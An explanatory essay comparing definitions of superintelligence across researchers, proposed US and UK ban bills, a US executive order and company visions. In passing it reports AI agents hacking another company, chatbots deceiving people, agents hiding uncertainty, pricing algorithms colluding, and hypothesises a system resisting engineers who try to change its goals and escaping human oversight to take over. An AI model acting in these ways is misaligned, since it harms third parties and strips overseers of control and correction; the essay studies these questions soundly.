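*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, divides intelligence into prediction, which means guessing what you will observe, and steering, which means finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. They define a superintelligence as much better than any human at almost every problem of both kinds, at least where there is room to do much better than humans.

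That last condition matters because some problems leave little room to improve on human performance. A careful ten-year-old never loses at noughts and crosses, so nobody can be much better at it, and nobody can be much better than anyone else at predicting a fair coin. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits election forecasts in a similar way. If most of the problems that decide who has power were like that, a system could meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition and still not gain much power from it. The two camps could then agree that a system was superintelligent but disagree about how dangerous it was.

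Position affects prediction only a little, mainly because some people have better information, but it affects steering a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares define steering as *finding* the right actions, so the fair comparison is between the actions a person and a machine would each find from the same starting point. Likewise, a chess program that loses after starting without its queen can still have been instrumentally efficient. Judging steering by outcomes instead would mean that Stalin steered the Soviet Union extremely well, which is Patel's problem again.

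If an AI with access to a company's bank accounts runs the company better than its human manager did, some of the improvement may come from the access rather than from greater intelligence. To find out how much, you would have to give the manager the same access.

### The American bill

Researchers can use several definitions of superintelligence, but a law that carries prison sentences needs a single one. A British minister told the House of Lords, in an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief, that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it could be achieved. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States nevertheless proposed banning it in September 2026.

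A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one would be banned.

Under the first, the ban covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in mental work, over "a broad range of domains or tasks". It would therefore cover a system that is only as good as an ordinary person at most kinds of mental work, which Genewein and colleagues would call an AGI and put far below superintelligence. "A broad range" is also a much weaker condition than "virtually all". The wording doesn't specify whether the standard is an average person or an expert, and it includes any system that someone could easily modify to meet that standard.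 AI systems already on sale in 2026 may well qualify, since they match most people at mathematics, programming, translation and much else.

The bill itself appears to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise reports that a system would have to exceed human cognitive ability. If so, AI that only matches human ability would be legal, but a system slightly better than the average person in 51% of domains would count as a superintelligence. By contrast, Bostrom's definition requires a system to be greatly better in virtually all domains.

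The second definition is a test of power. The summary covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government, and Stan reports that the bill text adds the destruction of humanity. Planning takes intelligence, but executing the plan also requires being in a position to act. Suppose an AI knows exactly how to disable a country's electricity grid but lacks one password. It can plan the attack but can't carry it out. If an engineer gives it the password, it may become a superintelligence under this definition, and if she later changes the password, it may stop being one, without any change in its intelligence.

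A less able system could also qualify if it could plan at all and controlled enough weapons. "Undermining" a government is much easier than overthrowing one, and many people of ordinary intelligence have undermined governments, though perhaps not in a way that disempowered humanity.

The 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, introduces a third idea by giving the bill's purpose as stopping AI oligarchs from "building machines humans cannot control". Neither definition mentions control. The bill would ban an AI that outperformed people at most things even if it always obeyed them, but not one that ignored its owner's instructions and wasn't good at much. The sponsors may think that a system smarter than people would eventually escape human control. Many researchers agree, but this is a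 prediction about superintelligence, not part of the word's meaning.

The bill also has two rules that don't depend on either definition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that one would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Today's chatbots can already deceive people, so which systems the rule banned would depend largely on how regulators interpreted it.

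The other rule would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Developers can count operations much more easily than they can compare a machine with humanity, but the count doesn't measure what a system can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year. At the lower rate, if a system took 2 × 10^25 operations to train one year, an equally capable system would take about 0.7 × 10^25 the next and fall below the limit.

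These details matter because offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced Britain's bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an ASI as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition in the bill as introduced, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, is almost identical.

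This definition does not compare systems with human thinking. A system could outperform every living scientist and still not qualify if it posed no threat to the authorities. A much simpler program might qualify if it adapted as it spread and knocked out the army's communications. Power in this sense also depends on the opponent. If Britain greatly improved its computer security, some systems would stop being superintelligent without changing. A system could also be superintelligent in Britain but not in a country with better defences.

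ControlAI also worked with Sobel on amending another bill. Their amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can endanger national security on its own, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition also lists effects, but it is stricter than the one in Sobel's bill because a system must be capable of all three, and few things that threaten Britain's security would also upend international stability.

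A prosecutor might find it very hard to prove that a system could defeat the armed forces. The bill therefore relies heavily on *precursor skills*, which are signs that a system is getting close. The minister in charge would have to list at least four:

1. breaking into computer systems
2. manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
3. obtaining money or credit
4. developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

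Under the draft, intentionally working to materially improve one of these skills can count as facilitating the development of an ASI. An individual could get a life sentence for that, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Automating AI research would also be an offence.

The third skill bears most directly on the relation between intelligence and power. The draft describes it as the ability to get enough money to acquire infrastructure, services or staff. A system with this skill can improve its own position, so ControlAI treats the ability to gain power as evidence that a system is near superintelligence. Because a new model starts with no money, its ability to get some is a much better guide to what it might do later than the power it already has.

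The draft also sensibly treats a system as having a skill "independently" even if people provide resources and access, or carry out its instructions, as long as they don't meaningfully direct what happens. An AI that persuaded a bank clerk to transfer money would be credited with the transfer. By the same rule, the orders that Atahualpa's subjects obeyed while Pizarro held him captive would count towards Pizarro's capability. This makes skill harder to distinguish from position, but it reflects how people usually gain power.

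The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons notes that very few bills from individual members do. On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government wouldn't support it.

### The American government's new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that aren't laws. He had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call.

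The executive order changes the name but not the legal meaning. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that "super intelligence" covers the technologies that federal law already defined as AI, and that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The definition comes from a law Congress enacted in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. It covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. According to the text of *15 U.S.C. § 9401* on Counsel Stack, such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

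A spam filter does all of this. It reads a message, compares it with a model of junk mail, predicts whether the message is junk and decides where to put it. A spam filter is therefore a Super Intelligence in the language of federal agencies. The definition doesn't count a system's position as intelligence, but it also sets no minimum for how well the system has to perform, so it can't be used to judge whether a system is more intelligent than a person.

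The legal definition may change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, a deadline that would have fallen at the end of November. Congress would then have to enact it. On 6 December, Giella still defined SI using the wording of the 2021 law.

In the meantime, usage is inconsistent. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) dates from more than two years before the order, but its title now uses the new term. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects that Giella counted in the announcement have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep it too, except when referring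 to a frontier language model that has reached or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

Lieu's exception points to a practical problem. A word for AI far beyond human ability is useful both to people who want to ban such systems and to people who want to build them. If an official now announces progress on Super Intelligence, the official could mean a machine that outthinks whole research fields or a better way of sorting forms. Sanders and Casar's bill avoids legal confusion by defining its own term, but a voter who learned the word from a federal website could reasonably think that Sanders and Casar want to ban spam filters.

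### The same systems under different definitions

The table applies five of these definitions to four imaginary systems. The answers for the two bills involve some guesswork, because no court has interpreted either text.

| System | Bostrom (2014) | Genewein and colleagues | Summary of the American bill | British bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats any team of experts at everything, but runs on an isolated computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
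| Matches an average office worker at most mental tasks | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mediocre at most things, but controls Britain's nuclear submarines | No | No | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
| Filters spam | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Britain's lawmakers have good reason to worry about the system with the submarines, even though no researcher discussed here would call it superintelligent. A security law is supposed to prevent damage, whether it comes from a highly intelligent system or from an unintelligent one that someone has put in charge of missiles. For that purpose, defining a system by its effects is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of intelligence.

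The isolated system is harder to classify because its status depends on what "can" means in the British bill. If "can" refers to what the system can do where it is now, the system is harmless, and a company could build it legally and would break the law only by connecting it to the internet. If "can" includes what the system could do after someone connected it, or after it persuaded someone to, a court would have to predict whether a very large lead in intelligence would produce power. Expert witnesses would disagree, and because the bill bans development as well as use, the court might have to decide before anyone had built the system.

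## Whether superintelligence must include judgement, cooperation or good aims

A system could outperform every team of experts and still do great harm to people. Some researchers and companies therefore want the definition of "superintelligence" to include cooperation, knowledge of one's own limits, or service to people, as well as performance or influence.

### Solipsistic superintelligence

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that most AI development treats the world as something that doesn't react. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, tune it against a fixed scoring program and test it on fixed benchmarks. Taken to its limit, this method would produce a *solipsistic superintelligence*, which could foresee almost anything except how others would respond to its arrival.

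Their opening example is set in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system is working as intended.

For example, suppose two booking companies earn 10 each per night if both book honestly. If only one hoards tables, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both hoard, they earn 5 each. An AI trained on records from an honest period learns that hoarding raises earnings from 10 to 12, but once both companies deploy it, each earns 5. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of difference the *train-test-deploy gap*.

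If the companies meet every night, honesty can also last. Suppose each books honestly until the other cheats, and then hoards forever. Cheating gains 2 tonight and loses 5 on every later night, so it brings no net gain if each night matters at least 2/7 as much as the night before. Permanent honesty and permanent hoarding are then both equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In this sense, cooperation isn't a skill that one system can have by itself.

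Genewein and colleagues reply that they informally base ASI on performance across all computable tasks, which already include cooperative tasks and changing environments. Maximising that performance therefore wouldn't, in principle, produce a solipsistic system. They concede that avoiding such a system in practice will probably require training and testing well beyond today's mostly static benchmarks. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

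The reply works for the ability to cooperate, with a technical exception. AIXI isn't computable, so the set of computable environments leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. But the universal intelligence formula counts only the agent's own reward, so it gives credit for honest booking or hoarding, whichever the environment rewards. An agent with a high score would therefore know how to cooperate but might not want to.

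Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a clever enough system could predict everyone's reactions and plan around them. First, people who know that a system is predicting them can change their behaviour in response, so the system has to predict their reaction to its prediction, and so on. Second, people may reject an arrangement they had no say in, however accurate the predictions behind it. The second reason matters only if the system needs people's consent, and a system with enough power might not need it.

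Cooperation can also be harmful. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without explicit agreement, which benefits sellers at their customers' expense. A definition of superintelligence that required cooperation would therefore have to specify with whom. Otherwise, a million copies of an AI working together to overthrow a government would meet the requirement.

### Machines that know their limits

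Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise. They see wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle, for example because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb, such as "trust your judgement" or "trust experts". Others are *metacognitive*: they help a person manage their own thinking, including which rule to follow when two conflict. In one example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history.

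Johnson and colleagues would rather give AI the right strategies than the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They suggest that wiser machines may not bring the dangers that smarter ones do, since people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. They leave open whether someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends, but another of their examples suggests that this is possible. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost and works out why, which would be just as useful if the candidate planned to abolish elections.

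The version published in 2026 offers a possible explanation for the link between wisdom and concern for others. Johnson and colleagues point out that serving the common good may be the best strategy even for selfish people if they deal with the same partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect. If this is the main explanation, it isn't reassuring about very powerful systems. The booking companies stayed honest because each could punish the other. A system that nobody can punish has no such reason to be considerate, just as a ruler shielded from his mistakes has less reason to learn.

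Later work suggests that AI's knowledge of its own limits is still uneven. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how far language models can monitor and manage their own thinking. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people. The models tended to lag behind people in metacognition and self-awareness, and some of these abilities didn't rise in step with a model's overall score.

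*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice conflicts in their evidence, try to resolve them and tell the user about any remaining doubt. More accurate agents weren't necessarily better at this. Some noticed a conflict early on but still gave a wrong answer without mentioning any uncertainty. An agent running on GPT-5 answered 58% of one set of questions correctly when the passages it received agreed, but only 3% when they contradicted each other. Changing the agents' standing instructions often made them report doubt more, but also made them less accurate. The study didn't test the best models available by late 2026, which may do better.

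Piran (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, proposes a test of whether a system changes its advice for good reasons. The system should revise a recommendation when an audit reveals a new risk, but not when a user just repeats a request more insistently. Piran calls this *selective corrigibility*. A system gets no credit for consistently repeating a bad answer. Nobody has validated the test yet. It relies on panels of experts and affected people to decide beforehand which answers are acceptable, so the scores will partly reflect the panels' values. Piran accepts this and doesn't claim to rank wisdom independently of culture.

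### Superintelligence that serves people

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, makes good aims part of the term's meaning. He describes very advanced AI that always works for people, tends to specialise in particular fields and has limited autonomy. His main example is a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best doctors. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

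This is a sensible plan for what to build, because a specialised system with little autonomy is easier to control. It works less well as a definition. Suleyman describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks, which a diagnostic system doesn't do. Putting safety into the name also doesn't show how to guarantee it, and Suleyman says that nobody he has met can give a reassuring answer about how to do that.

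Whether a system that harms people can still count as a humanist superintelligence also depends on the exact wording of the definition. In another statement, Suleyman calls humanist superintelligence AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". Suppose a system meant to help patients starts deceiving them. It still qualifies if the definition requires only that its makers designed it to serve people. A definition that requires a system always to serve people would exclude it, but then no failure could ever count against the idea of humanist superintelligence.

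Meta's version specifies who holds the system. In a July 2025 letter quoted by PPC Land, Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that people could direct towards what they value in their own lives. Fortune (2025) reports his warning that AI could otherwise become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". In a second letter, in August 2026, he argued that distributing AI widely would guard against concentrated power, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

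"Personal" describes who has a model, not how intelligent it is. The same model is personal if a billion people have it but not if one government keeps it to itself. Who has it may well matter more than its intelligence. But equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power if one owner can pay to run a million copies and another can afford only one. Owners also may not control their systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the second letter appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

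### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, because intelligence and goals are like two axes at right angles on a graph. For example, an extremely intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

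By "intelligence", Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Such skill is useful for any goal, good or bad. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, but he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a system whose overriding goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it would still be true if training on human writing made humane goals much more likely than a goal like counting grains of sand, as it could.

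Human history offers some support for the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* lists scientists who behaved appallingly, such as Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist who became a Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. These cases show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. The two may still be related in people, but that would be consistent with the thesis.

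A system would not necessarily outgrow a bad goal as it became more intelligent. If the sand counter came to want something else, it would count less sand, so it has a reason to protect its goal. Bostrom describes situations in which an agent might change its goals anyway. For example, it could make keeping promises a final goal and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. A selfish agent could become genuinely cooperative this way, but it would not have this reason to change if it could take what it wanted without making deals.

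Moral realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, can reply that goals, like beliefs, may be mistaken. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This looks like a failure of reason, so a mind better at finding mistakes would presumably give up such a preference, and it might give up cruelty too. Bostrom's own 1998 definition of superintelligence helps the realists a little, because a mind much better than ours in practically every field would presumably be better at moral philosophy.

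Bostrom replies that Parfit's man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could plan perfectly around his indifference to future Tuesdays. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be a superb planner and lack the capacity to understand them. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate action, a machine could also understand moral facts and not care about them. Superintelligence would be reliably good only if it discovered the moral truth and that discovery overrode its existing goals. Realists haven't shown that either would happen.

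A definition of superintelligence doesn't have to settle this dispute. If the realists are right, every superintelligent system will have good aims, so requiring good aims will exclude nothing. If they are wrong, the requirement will exclude the systems people most need to worry about, and superintelligence will be safe by definition even while an extremely capable machine is taking over.

### Self-correction without good aims

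Judgement is different from good aims, because an agent needs accurate beliefs to achieve almost any goal. An agent that aims to count grains of sand will get the wrong total if it counts the same beach twice without noticing. This is a good reason to take a middle position and define superintelligence to include accurate self-correction but not good aims.

Performing well across a wide enough range of tasks would already require this ability, but most practical tests grade only final answers. Suppose system A gets 90 of 100 questions right and never expresses doubt. System B gets 85 right and flags 15 answers for a person to check, including 10 of its 15 errors. A test that counted only correct answers would rank A first, but A leaves 10 unflagged errors and B leaves 5. If checking always fixes a flagged error, B is the better system whenever an unflagged error is more than three times as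 bad as having to check an answer.

A system can also correct its own mistakes without letting others correct its goals. The sand counter would fix its arithmetic, but it would have a reason to resist an engineer who wanted it to count something else. If its goals were harmful, better self-correction would make it more dangerous, because people would have fewer mistakes to exploit.

### Five cases under the main definitions

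The table omits the requirement that a superintelligence be artificial, so that it can include a dictator, a company and a market. It also omits personal superintelligence, which depends on who has the system.

| Definition | Dictator | Large company | Stock market | AlphaFold | 2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's broad definition, judged by results | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
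| Bostrom's 2014 definition | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Better than large teams of experts at virtually everything | No | No | No | No | No |
| Summary of the American bill | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| British bill | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Humanist superintelligence | No | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Bostrom's 2014 definition plus accurate self-correction | No | No | No | No | Probably not |

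The dictator qualifies under the first definition because people obey him. He also meets the American summary's standard for mental work, as most people would. Whether he qualifies under the British bill depends on his army's loyalty. A company might qualify under the same bill if it ran a country's military satellites and could cripple the armed forces by switching them off.

The stock market fails the first test because it has no goals. The British bill's definition is harder to apply because it doesn't require goals. In 2022, investors sold British government bonds so fast after a package of unfunded tax cuts that the prime minister abandoned most of it and soon resigned. The bond market had made a government's policy ineffective, though calling this serious damage to national security would be an exaggeration.

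Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaFold as superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. Yet it fits the idea of humanist superintelligence rather well, since it is specialised, has no autonomy and helps medical researchers. It also estimates how reliable each part of a predicted protein shape is. Anyone who thinks superintelligence has to be general will still not consider it superintelligent.

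Frontier models are the most disputed case. They probably meet the American summary's standard, but Bostrom's definition requires much more, and they still do poorly at some open-ended work. Someone who compared them with an average person instead of an expert might reasonably call them superintelligent. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 showed one skill relevant under the British bill, but defeating a country's armed forces is far harder. Because of the break-in, those agents don't count as humanist superintelligence if the term means AI that always serves people, but they could if it means only AI designed to serve people.
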